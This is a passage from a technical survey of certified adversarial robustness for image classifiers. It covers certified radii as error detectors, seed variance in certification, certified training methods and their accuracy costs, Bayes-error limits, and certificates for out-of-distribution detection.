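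$$0.95\,p + 0.05\,(1 - p),$$

which never exceeds 95%. The unfamiliar signs are as far from the boundary as the signs they resemble, so no budget removes them without removing those signs as well. Something similar may happen to Franco and colleagues' networks when the images are scaled.

Convex relaxation can also certify deliberately constructed errors. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a method that searches for regions of adversarial examples and uses verifiers such as DeepPoly to prove that the network assigns every point in them to the wrong target class.

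Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, object that one cannot tell from a measure of robustness whether an input is misclassified, because an input near the boundary could be on either side of it. This is right for a single input. In the model above, an input at the boundary has an even chance of being misclassified, but that chance falls as the radius grows. So a large radius is better evidence that a prediction is right than a small radius is that it is wrong. This fits the traffic sign results, where most uncertified predictions were still correct.

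### Whether more robust networks are better at revealing errors

Franco and colleagues also claim that certificates separate right from wrong predictions better for networks that are easier to certify. Their best evidence comes from two convolutional networks, of which the adversarially trained one has the higher AUC on all four sets of images, by 2.0 points on the unchanged images and 8.2 on the rotated ones.

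The difference on the unchanged images is small. The adversarially trained network misclassifies about 440 of these images and the plainly trained network about 350, and with samples of this size each AUC could have a standard error of about one point. The difference could also come from the random seed, because there is only one network for each kind of training. Traub and colleagues measure the average share of wrong predictions accepted over all certified fractions. On this measure, the plainly trained network does better on the unchanged images (0.012 compared with 0.015) and the blurred ones. The adversarially trained network does better on the rotated images (0.086 compared with 0.137) and slightly better on the scaled ones.

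Yan and Weng tested the claim more directly, with radii estimated by attacks. In their test on ResNet18, a standard residual network, adversarial training increased the median radii of both correct and wrong predictions but left the AUC at about 0.825. They also tried what they call reverse adversarial training, which changes each training image in the direction that lowers the loss, so that training puts little penalty on mistakes that a small change would fix. The median radii fell to 0.00025 for correct predictions and 0.000045 for wrong ones, and the AUC was again about 0.825.

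A second experiment on CIFAR-10, with the larger network WideResNet-28, had a different outcome. Adversarial training raised the AUC from 0.926 to 0.955, as Franco and colleagues would predict, but reverse adversarial training raised it almost as much, to 0.950. If reverse adversarial training shrinks this network's radii, as it did ResNet18's, larger radii can't explain the improvement.

Yan and Weng combined the two methods in what they call radius aware training. If the network currently classifies an image correctly, they train on the worst change within a budget of 0.001, which should push the boundary away from the image. If the network misclassifies the image, they train on the most favorable change, so the boundary can stay close. This gave an AUC of 0.959 on WideResNet-28, but the difference from ordinary adversarial training is within the variation between runs, and there were only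 three runs per method.

Both studies are consistent with the view that a network's radii reveal errors only if it treats correct and misclassified inputs differently. Adversarial training only sometimes has this effect. When the radii are certified, the relaxation can also change their order. The six-layer fully connected network of Franco and colleagues has a lower AUC than the four-layer one (75.8 compared with 81.4), despite slightly higher accuracy. They attribute this to larger fully connected networks being harder to certify. A complete verifier might show whether the relaxation causes the lower AUC or whether the six-layer network's true radii separate errors less well.

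### Radius and softmax confidence

Most classifiers already come with a simple confidence score. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the confidence is the number for the predicted class c:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}.$$

With two classes, softmax confidence depends only on the margin m and equals 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The certified radius also depends on how quickly the margin falls as the input changes. Multiplying all the logits by 10 would raise the confidence of every prediction but leave every certified radius unchanged.

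The faster of Yan and Weng's two methods, RR-Fast, makes the connection explicit. It chooses one direction in which to change the pixels, based on the gradient of the loss, and estimates how fast each logit changes in that direction. If $s_j$ is the rate for class j, the estimated radius is

$$\min_{j:\, s_j > s_c} \frac{f_c - f_j}{s_j - s_c}.$$

Each fraction is the distance at which another class's logit would equal the predicted class's logit if the logits kept changing at their current rates. The slower method, RR-BS, searches in the same direction for the distance at which the prediction actually changes. It doubles the distance until the prediction changes, then uses bisection.

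Yan and Weng compared these scores on CIFAR-10, using WideResNet-28 with radius aware training. FAB is an attack designed to find small changes.

| Score | AUC | Correct predictions rejected when 95% of errors are | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.937 | 33.8% | 952 |
| RR-Fast | 0.957 | 16.2% | 825 |
| RR-BS | 0.959 | 13.7% | 60 |
| RR-BS with PGD | 0.965 | 13.5% | 9 |
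| FAB | 0.963 | 14.3% | 18 |
| DeepFool | 0.958 | 17.2% | 6 |

All the radius scores have a higher AUC than softmax confidence, and the crude linear estimate is nearly as good as the compute-intensive attacks. This suggests that an error detector does not need precise radii. The 33.8% for softmax confidence is very uncertain, because it varied by about 20 points between runs. The training method also favors the radius, since it is designed to separate the radii of right and wrong predictions. But the radius also had a higher AUC after standard training, at 0.926 compared with 0.898 for softmax confidence.

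On harder datasets, the radius lost its advantage over softmax confidence. After radius-aware training, the two scores had almost the same AUC on CIFAR-100 with WideResNet-28 (0.893 for the radius from RR-BS and 0.894 for softmax confidence). Softmax confidence was slightly ahead with another network on CIFAR-100, and further ahead on ImageNet (0.868 to 0.847).

The radius seems most useful where networks are overconfident. Qin and colleagues found that average confidence exceeded accuracy in all ten distance groups. The gap was generally largest for images close to the boundary and small for those furthest from it, though on ImageNet the closest group was relatively well calibrated. Yan and Weng considered only predictions above a confidence threshold and found that every score became worse at detecting errors as they raised it, though the radius worsened least.

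For adversarially trained networks, the logits alone may give nearly the same ranking as the radius. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated radii with FAB for 32 such networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then compared the ranking of the test images by radius with their ranking by logit margin. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. τ was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks, and 0.28 and 0.43 for the other two. A τ of 0.75 means about seven in eight pairs are in the same order. Computing the logit margin takes a single run of the network, so for most of these networks it is a quick substitute for the radius as a measure of robustness. They did not test how well the margin detects errors.

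For some networks, the certified radius and the logit margin rank inputs identically. Brau and colleagues review networks designed to provide a certified radius without a separate verifier. If a known constant L limits how fast every margin can change with distance, an input with margin m is certified up to distance m/L. Dividing every margin by L preserves their order, so both measures have the same ROC curve for detecting errors.

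With randomized smoothing, however, an image can have a large certified radius even though the network has little confidence in its label, as Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*. If the network gives the same label to at least a fraction p of all possible noisy copies of the image, with p above one half, the certified ℓ2 radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. At p = 95% the radius is 1.64σ, whether the network is 51% or 99% confident in the label of each copy. Their alternative instead averages the confidence scores and certifies that the average stays above a chosen level.

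A certified radius from convex relaxation takes far longer to compute than any of these scores. Bisection with GPUPoly would take about 14 seconds per image on Franco and colleagues' largest network. In Yan and Weng's tests, softmax confidence and RR-Fast each took roughly a millisecond per image, although the networks and hardware were different.

None of these studies shows whether the extra time leads to better error detection. Franco and colleagues compare certificates with softmax confidence only for recognizing images from other datasets. Wong and Kolter report certified radii but no confidence scores, and Yan and Weng compare confidence only with radii from attacks. A direct comparison would need the softmax AUC for networks whose certified radii are already known. For the four traffic sign networks, computing it would take one forward pass per test image.

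## Certified fraction and accuracy across networks

Within a single network, correct predictions usually have larger certified radii than wrong ones. But when two networks are compared, the more accurate one often does not have the larger certified fraction.

Certified accuracy counts only correctly classified inputs, so it cannot exceed the network's accuracy. The certified fraction can exceed accuracy because it also counts misclassified inputs whose predictions are certified.

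At larger budgets, certified accuracy can lie anywhere between zero and the network's accuracy. A network can be robust but hard to certify, and Brau and colleagues point out that a network can also be easy to certify but not robust. For example, a linear classifier is easy to certify exactly, but its certified radii are small if its margins are small.

### Ten networks that differ only in their seed

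Le and Cao trained ten copies of a four-layer residual network on MNIST, changing only the random seed. They stopped training once test accuracy reached 99.4%, so the ten accuracies were close, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, or about six of the 10,000 test images. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

A repeat of the experiment used a NASA dataset of Mars photographs, where the network detects whether an image contains frost. The images were shrunk to the MNIST format, and training stopped at 84% accuracy. The standard deviation of the accuracy was 0.198 points.

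| Dataset | ε | Mean certified fraction | Standard deviation across seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 |

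The gap between the best and worst MNIST networks reached 83 points. Even fairly similar networks can differ this much where the certified fraction falls steeply with ε, because a small change in the certified radii then changes the fraction a lot. Suppose a network's 100 test images have certified radii spread evenly between 0.0055 and 0.0085. At ε = 0.007, the verifier certifies 50 of them. If every radius is 10% larger in a second network, it certifies 71 at the same ε. At ε = 0.005, it certifies all 100 for both networks.

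The MNIST curve is about this steep, with the mean certified fraction falling by 59 points between 0.006 and 0.008, or roughly 30 points for each 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a shift in the radii of about 0.001, a quarter of a brightness level. The Mars frost networks also varied most where their mean curve fell fastest, at 0.0009. Part of the variation may come from the verifier, because an image counts as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time, even if the network is robust there.

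With only 100 images, some variation is due to chance. If each of ten networks had an independent 50% chance of a certificate on each image, their certified fractions would have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Chance could therefore explain most of the variation between the Mars frost networks at the smaller budgets, but not the variation on MNIST.

Le and Cao also tested whether a seed that does well on one set of images does well on another. They split the 100 images into halves and correlated the networks' results on one half with their results on the other. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.97 at every budget. On Mars frost it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, and they conclude that a seed that does well on one set of images can't be relied on to do well on new data. However, the low correlations are weak evidence for this, because results on only 50 images are noisy and the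 networks differed little from one another.

Le and Cao compared these standard deviations with the largest improvements in certified robustness reported in 11 papers, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points and the second largest was 8.5. The MNIST standard deviation is clearly larger than both. The largest standard deviation on Mars frost is significantly above 8.5 (p = 0.046) but not above 9.85 (p = 0.17). These results are a good reason to ask for several seeds per method, but they do not show that the published improvements are illusory, because Le and Cao used standard training and seeds may matter less after certified training. They describe their results, which come from ten seeds and one architecture, as preliminary.

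### What certified training costs

Certified training changes the certified fraction far more than the seed does, and it usually lowers accuracy. Wong and Kolter start from the lower bounds that their dual calculation gives on the margin between the true label y and every other class. If $J_j$ is the bound for class j, the worst cross-entropy loss in the ball satisfies

$$\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(f(x'), y) \;\le\; \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-J_j}\Bigr).$$

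This holds because the cross-entropy loss depends only on the margins and rises as they shrink. The right side is differentiable almost everywhere in the weights, so ordinary gradient training can lower it. On MNIST, this training took five hours on one GPU, 100 to 1,000 times as long as standard training.

The table gives their results on four datasets. HAR contains recordings of human activity from smartphone sensors, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The robust error bound is 100% minus the certified accuracy.

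| Dataset | ε | Test error, plain | Test error, certified training | Robust error bound, plain | Robust error bound, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 100% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% | 100% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | 4.95% | 7.80% | 81.56% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 16.01% | 20.38% | 100% | 40.67% |

In every pair, the less accurate network has much higher certified accuracy. On MNIST, it makes 73 more errors per 10,000 images, which many users would accept. On Fashion-MNIST, its error rate is more than twice that of the more accurate network.

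Later methods reduced this drop in accuracy, although they train with looser bounds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that interval bounds, the loosest of the common relaxations, give better results in training than tighter ones. The usual explanation is that the loss from interval bounds changes more smoothly with the weights, which makes it easier to minimize.

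Most current methods mix this loss with the loss on an attacked image. The simplest version, MTL-IBP, minimizes

$$(1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}.$$

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is training on interval bounds alone. For values in between, the mixture may be lower than the true worst-case loss. The proof is still sound, because it comes from a verifier that checks the trained network.

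Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, lowered α in steps from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, using a similar loss. Accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose as α fell. Certified accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply, so the more accurate networks had more certificates when the interval term was strong but fewer when it was very weak.

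### Current results on CIFAR-10

The best recent results for ReLU networks come from distillation, in which a student network learns partly from the outputs of a trained teacher network. The teacher is adversarially trained, so it is accurate and resists attacks but is very hard to certify. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the student to produce values close to the teacher's in the last hidden layer. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, trains the student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the unmodified one. Both methods add a loss based on interval bounds.

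Melis and colleagues list the following figures for CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the accuracy on unmodified images, followed by the certified accuracy.

| Method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% |
| Interval bounds alone | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% |
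| SortNet (not a ReLU network) | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% |
| Adversarially trained teacher | 88.67% / about 0% | 73.55% / about 0% |

At 2/255, the newer methods improve on interval bounds alone by more than 10 points in accuracy and about 9 in certified accuracy. At 8/255, they gain several points of accuracy but almost no certified accuracy, and the best certified result comes from a network that does not use ReLUs.

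The ranking of the top three is uncertain. AD-CERT leads CC-Dist by 0.48 points at 2/255, which is about the standard error of a single result on 10,000 images. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own setup, its certified accuracy was 59.80% instead of 64.60%. This 4.80-point gap is ten times AD-CERT's lead, and they suggest that more tuning or a different teacher might close part of it.

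Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object to comparing methods by single results because tuning affects those results so much. Each method has settings that trade accuracy against certified accuracy, and researchers usually publish one point on that curve. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for each method's Pareto front, the set of results for which neither measure can improve without the other getting worse. To save time, they used a fast incomplete verifier during the search and a complete one only at the end. For most methods, they found settings that beat the published ones on both measures. No method was best everywhere: SABR, which computes interval bounds on a small box around an attacked image, did best at high accuracy, and MTL-IBP did best at high certified accuracy. They conclude that progress in recent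 years has been smaller than it appears from the papers, especially at larger budgets.

The teacher's figure of "about 0%" is based on only the first ten images. α,β-CROWN certified none of them within 1,000 seconds, so the true certified accuracy could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Smaller networks can have much higher certified accuracy after adversarial training. The mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues certified 93% of images for one such network on MNIST.

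On CIFAR-10, the teachers are more accurate than their students under AutoAttack, with 72.41% against 68.39% at 2/255 and 41.99% against 36.69% at 8/255. A user worried only about known attacks would choose the teacher, which is also 20 points more accurate on unmodified images at 8/255. The student, however, is guaranteed an accuracy of at least 35.84% on the test set under any attack within 8/255, including future ones.

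### Whether overlapping classes set a limit

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that better training can only go so far. If the same image could belong to either of two classes, no classifier can be right every time. The lowest possible error rate is called the Bayes error:

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\,1 - \max_k P(k \mid x)\,\bigr].$$

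Requiring robustness lowers the best achievable accuracy. In the earlier model with two normal distributions, the best classifier uses the sign of x and is right 84% of the time, so the Bayes error is 16%. For its prediction to be both correct and robust at ε = 0.5, the input must be at least 0.5 from zero on the correct side, which happens 69% of the time. At ε = 1, this falls to 50%, the same accuracy as always predicting one class.

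For real data, Zhang and Sun reason that robustness requires every point in the ball around an input to have that input's label. Training for robustness therefore amounts to fitting a blurred version of the data, in which each class is spread over the balls around its inputs. They prove that this blurring never reduces the Bayes error. On a synthetic dataset of two interlocking half-moons, it raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% at ε = 0.15.

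They then estimate the highest possible certified accuracy by counting as failures all inputs within ε of the best boundary for the blurred data, plus any inputs farther away that are still misclassified. For the half-moons this gives 85.72%, and a network with certified training reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 the estimate is 67.49%, only 2.4 points above AD-CERT's 65.08%. The estimate falls as the budget grows.

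The CIFAR-10 figure is doubtful because it depends on the distribution of images in each class, which nobody knows. Zhang and Sun estimate it with kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on every sample and adds up the bumps. With 3,072 numbers per image, such estimates are unreliable, and the bumps themselves can make classes overlap.

The formula is also only approximate, because it draws the inputs from the blurred data, whereas real test inputs are not blurred. In the model with two normal distributions at ε = 0.5, it gives a limit of 68.4%, slightly less than the 69.1% that the sign classifier actually achieves. (Zhang and Sun also prove a stricter limit, but for a definition of robustness that requires the right answer for every label a nearby input could have. In the same model, where any input could belong to either class, that limit would be zero.)

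Accuracy under attack also suggests that the supposed limit of 67.49% is too low. The teacher reaches 72.41% under AutoAttack at 2/255, so the limit can hold only if AutoAttack misses adversarial examples for at least 4.9% of the test images. Brau and colleagues cite a network that reaches 74% under attack on CIFAR-10, where the standard benchmark uses the larger budget of 8/255. A scaling law fitted in the same work levels off at about 90%. None of these figures is certified, so they don't refute the limit.

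Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, reject the assumption that classes overlap. If any two natural images with different labels are at least 2ε apart, a classifier can in principle be perfectly accurate and robust at ε. They cite evidence that standard datasets meet this condition and argue that robustness makes little sense where an image has two equally valid labels. Zhang and Sun reply that photographs lose information, and that people disagreed about the labels of more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they reviewed.

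The two positions are partly compatible. A finite dataset can be well separated even if the distribution it was drawn from is not, and people may disagree about a blurry image that has no close neighbor in another class. Separation guarantees that a suitable classifier exists, but Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that such a classifier may be hard to learn, and that a ReLU network may need much more capacity to be certifiable than to be merely robust.

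### When certification is worthwhile

Given these costs, researchers disagree about where certification is useful. Mangal and colleagues distinguish three uses: training a network, measuring a finished one, and accepting or rejecting single predictions at run time. They contend that certification is "primarily useful within the certified-training paradigm". On other networks, fast verifiers prove too little and complete ones take too long. Their example is a small adversarially trained residual network on which the best tools needed up to five minutes per image to settle 80% of cases.

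For a finished network, they prove that certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy against any attacker who stays within the budget. The proof assumes that the true classes are separated and that no change within the budget alters the true class. The limit applies to the whole distribution of inputs, so a test set only estimates it. With 10,000 test inputs, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives 95% confidence that the true certified accuracy is at most 1.2 points below the measured one. With 100 inputs, as in Le and Cao's study, the true value could be up to 12 points lower at the same confidence.

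Speed matters most at run time. Mangal and colleagues consider linear relaxations too slow for this and prefer networks with a known limit on how fast their outputs can change, for which a certificate takes one forward pass. In 2026, Brau and colleagues still judge relaxation-based verifiers too slow for real-time systems. If a system rejects uncertified inputs, attackers can also make it useless by causing it to reject harmless inputs.

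Franco and colleagues nevertheless certify networks after training to find out which predictions to trust. At a budget of 0.003, they can still certify about three quarters of the images on one plainly trained network. Mangal and colleagues' objection is strongest for large networks and for budgets large enough to stop a real attacker. A user who only wants to sort predictions by how likely they are to be correct can use much smaller budgets, and so keep the more accurate network.

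## Certificates for inputs unlike the training data

A traffic sign classifier assigns every image to one of its sign classes, even a photograph of a cat. Such inputs, usually called out-of-distribution, belong to none of the classes, so any prediction for them is wrong. Inputs far enough from the training data keep their certificates at larger budgets than familiar inputs do, so they can't be detected by checking which inputs lose their certificates at small budgets.

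### Why certified radii grow far from the data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that ReLU networks become almost fully confident far from the data. Franco and colleagues extended the argument to certificates. Both proofs multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it along a ray from the origin.

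A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is affine in each. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one never returns to it. Beyond some α, the ray therefore stays in a single region for good. There the logits are Vz + a, where the matrix V has one row $v_j$ for each class. If k is the class with the largest value of $v_k \cdot x$, its margin over class j at the point αx is

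$$\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + a_k - a_j.$$

This margin grows linearly with α, and softmax confidence approaches 100%. The margin's gradient, $v_k - v_j$, stays the same. While the ball stays inside the region, the formula for small budgets applies, so the robust radius is the smallest ratio of the margin to $\lVert v_k - v_j \rVert_1$ over all rival classes. The radius therefore also grows with α.

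The proof requires that V has no identical rows, since two classes with identical rows could both score above all the others while the difference between their scores stays fixed. If the rows are distinct, ties occur only in exceptional directions, so the result holds for almost every x. Hein and colleagues consider the requirement of distinct rows very weak for a normally trained network.

The whole ball must also lie in the linear region. Franco and colleagues assume this, but for ℓ∞ balls it follows in almost every direction. Each pre-activation is affine in the region, so unless it is constant, its distance from zero grows in proportion to α, as does the budget needed to switch its ReLU. As long as the budget is too small to switch any ReLU, linear relaxations are exact, so the certified radius grows with the robust radius. Franco and colleagues confirmed the linear growth by scaling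 one input by factors of up to 10,000.

The two-ReLU network from earlier sections has a decision boundary at x = 0.8. For x > 0.8, the rival class has a margin of 0.5x − 0.4. At x = 10, the margin is 4.6, the confidence is 99% and the robust radius is 9.2. At x = 100, the radius is 99.2. For negative x, which is the case that the condition on V excludes, both ReLUs are inactive, so the margin stays at 1 and the confidence at 73%. The robust radius still grows as x moves away from the boundary, reaching 10.8 at x = −10. A prediction can therefore have a large certified radius and low confidence if the network is flat around the input.

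### Whether real images are far enough away

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no image is arbitrarily far from the training data. Franco and colleagues concede that the setting of their theorem is unlikely in practice.

To measure how far out the effect begins, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. For plainly trained networks, the median scaling factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 on SVHN, and most of the scaled images were no longer valid because they had pixel values outside the permitted range. When the researchers moved these values back into range, at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. So valid images can also get extreme confidence, although the theorem does not cover them. Training the CIFAR-10 network to have low confidence around noise images raised the median scaling factor to 45.3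 and reduced the share of overconfident valid images from 99.9% to 3.4%.

Networks are often less confident on real photographs that differ from their training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that a network's outputs usually move toward a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. The values in the later layers shrink, so the biases increasingly determine the output. The constant is close to the class frequencies in the training data, which usually means low confidence. The effect on the certified radius is hard to predict, because the margin and its gradient may both shrink.

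Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, measured distances to the decision boundaries in the last hidden layer instead of in pixel space. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10 images were on average further from the boundaries than SVHN images of house numbers. But in both groups, the distance grew as the hidden values moved away from their average on the training data, so some SVHN images were as far from the boundaries as many CIFAR-10 images. Dividing each image's distance to the boundaries by its distance from that average separated the groups better. Across four datasets unlike the training data, the resulting score had an average AUC of 94.2 (on a scale of 0 to 100), compared with 90.1 for softmax confidence.

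Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, also use the last hidden layer, treating extreme values there as a sign of overconfidence. This raised the AUC of existing detectors by more than ten points in some cases.

### Certificates compared with standard detectors

Franco and colleagues tested whether certificates can detect images unlike the training data. They varied the perturbation budget as before, but counted each certified image from the familiar test set as a true positive, whether or not the network classified it correctly, and each certified unfamiliar image as a false positive.

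GPUPoly's certificates were compared with four standard scores. The simplest is softmax confidence. ODIN rescales the logits and changes the image slightly to raise the confidence before measuring it. The Mahalanobis score measures how far the network's hidden values are from those of the training images, adjusted for their spread. The energy score is computed from the sum of the exponentials of all the logits.

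The table gives some of the AUCs, multiplied by 100. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters. All the networks are convolutional except the fully connected one in the third row. Outlier exposure is a training method that uses foreign images.

| Familiar / foreign images | Training | Certificate | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST / KMNIST | Plain | 87.1 | 85.5 | 85.3 | 92.0 | 85.3 |
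| MNIST / Fashion-MNIST | Plain | 78.3 | 85.7 | 85.0 | 91.9 | 83.5 |
| MNIST / KMNIST | Outlier exposure | 94.1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | Plain | 65.8 | 75.4 | 82.4 | 89.8 | 69.2 |
| GTSRB / CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 55.4 | 58.1 | 64.0 | 73.8 | 54.1 |
| GTSRB / SVHN | Adversarial | 70.3 | 83.7 | 88.2 | 89.0 | 80.0 |
| GTSRB / CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 18.9 | 97.9 | 99.9 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
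| GTSRB / SVHN | Outlier exposure | 34.2 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 97.5 |

Certificates did best with KMNIST as the foreign dataset. For the plainly trained network, their AUC was 1.6 points higher than that of softmax confidence. This lead is small given the AUC's standard error of nearly one point, which comes from running GPUPoly on only 1,000 images per test set. At the budget where the verifier certified 95% of the digits, it certified 39% of the Japanese characters in KMNIST, while a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of the digits accepted 51% of the characters. For a similar network trained on noisy images, certificates had the highest AUC of all five scores, at 90.2.

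On color images, certificates were usually worse than the standard scores at detecting inputs unlike the training data. Franco and colleagues describe the results for adversarially trained networks as similar to those of standard detectors, but the certificate AUC for distinguishing traffic signs from house numbers was 13 points below that of softmax confidence.

### Why the ranking reverses after outlier exposure

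Outlier exposure adds unlabeled foreign images to the training data and penalizes confident predictions on them. With N familiar images $x_i$, M foreign images $\tilde x_j$ and K classes, the training loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} L(f(x_i), y_i) \;-\; \frac{\kappa}{MK}\sum_{j}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(\tilde x_j),$$

where $p_k$ is the softmax probability of class k and κ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is smallest when all classes have the same probability. For the traffic sign network, the foreign training images were cropped ImageNet photographs.

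An AUC of 18.9 means that a random CIFAR-10 image has a larger certified radius than a random traffic sign about 81% of the time. At the budget where the verifier certifies 95% of the traffic signs, it certifies 99.3% of the CIFAR-10 images. Treating a small radius as evidence that an image is familiar would give an AUC of 81.1, so the radii do help distinguish the two datasets. But the same rule would fail on the other networks, where familiar images tend to have larger radii.

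One of the two reasons Franco and colleagues give for the reversal is that outlier exposure makes the gradients irregular, so verification fails for familiar and foreign images alike. But if the irregularity affected both groups equally, the curve would move toward the diagonal and the AUC would not fall below 50.

Their other explanation is that outlier exposure lowers accuracy on familiar images and leaves foreign images with more stable gradients and a larger region in which the prediction holds. Lower accuracy can't be the main cause, because the network trained with PGD is even less accurate (81.4%, compared with 83.3% for the one with outlier exposure), yet its certificate AUCs are between 55 and 70. They also see the reversal as confirmation of their theorem, but the theorem applies to ReLU networks however they were trained, and the other three traffic sign networks had AUCs above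 50 on the same foreign images.

The part about stable gradients is more convincing, and it does not depend on accuracy. A network can give all classes nearly equal probabilities on foreign images by becoming almost constant there. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) points out that every neuron in some layer may be inactive on foreign images, which makes all gradients zero. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) warns that attacks on networks trained with foreign images can fail because the gradients are exactly zero.

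In such a region, even a tiny margin can give a large radius. Suppose a traffic sign has a margin of 10 and the absolute values in the margin's gradient sum to 2,000. If the network is affine nearby, the robust radius is 0.005. A foreign image with a margin of 0.01 and a gradient sum of 0.5 has a radius of 0.02, four times as large. If all 43 of the foreign image's logits are nearly equal, its softmax confidence is just over 2%. This would explain why softmax confidence detects the foreign images almost perfectly while certificates rank them in the wrong order.

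Measuring the margins and gradients of the traffic sign network on both groups would test this explanation. The explanation can't be complete, because outlier exposure did not reverse the ranking on MNIST, where the certificate AUCs after outlier exposure were between 82 and 94. The MNIST networks were fully connected and trained with different foreign images, and it is unclear which difference matters.

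A detector can use stability without this problem if it measures how far the confidence falls instead of whether the prediction changes. In *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) found that small changes lower the confidence more for foreign images than for familiar ones. Their method takes a few gradient steps to lower the confidence and uses the lowest confidence reached as the score, so an image in a flat region with low confidence still scores low. They tested it on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. The share of CIFAR-100 images accepted fell from 45% with ordinary softmax confidence to 31% with the new score, while the AUC rose only from 89.4 to 89.8.

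### Certifying low confidence

A verifier can also prove that the network's confidence stays low throughout the ball around a foreign image. This protects a detector based on confidence from an attacker who makes small changes to a foreign image so that the system accepts it. Bitterwolf and colleagues use interval bounds for this purpose in a method called GOOD. If $U_{kl}$ is a proved upper limit on the difference between logits k and l in the ball, then

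$$\text{confidence} \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-U_{kl}}}, \qquad U_{kk} = 0.$$

For example, if there are ten classes and no two logits differ by more than 1, the confidence is at most 23%. The training lowers such bounds on images unlike the training data. An input can have both this certificate and an ordinary robustness certificate, since the predicted class may stay the same throughout the ball while its confidence stays low.

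Meinke and colleagues split the work between two networks in their method, ProoD. A small discriminator d(x), trained with interval bounds, estimates the probability that x is familiar. An ordinary classifier, trained with outlier exposure, supplies the class probabilities q(y | x). The combined output is

$$p(y \mid x) = d(x)\,q(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - d(x)}{K}.$$

Since q is never above 1, only d needs a bound. If d is at most 0.2 throughout the ball and there are ten classes, the confidence is at most 28%, whatever the classifier outputs. The classifier can be large and accurate because its output needs no further bound.

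ProoD also removes the overconfidence far from the data. All the weights in the discriminator's output layer are negative, and the ReLU outputs they multiply grow along almost any ray. The discriminator's logit therefore falls without limit, d(x) approaches zero, and every class probability approaches 1/K. The formula preserves the order of the class probabilities, so the predicted class stays the same. The radius of an ordinary robustness certificate would still grow, and only the low confidence would indicate that the input is far from the data.

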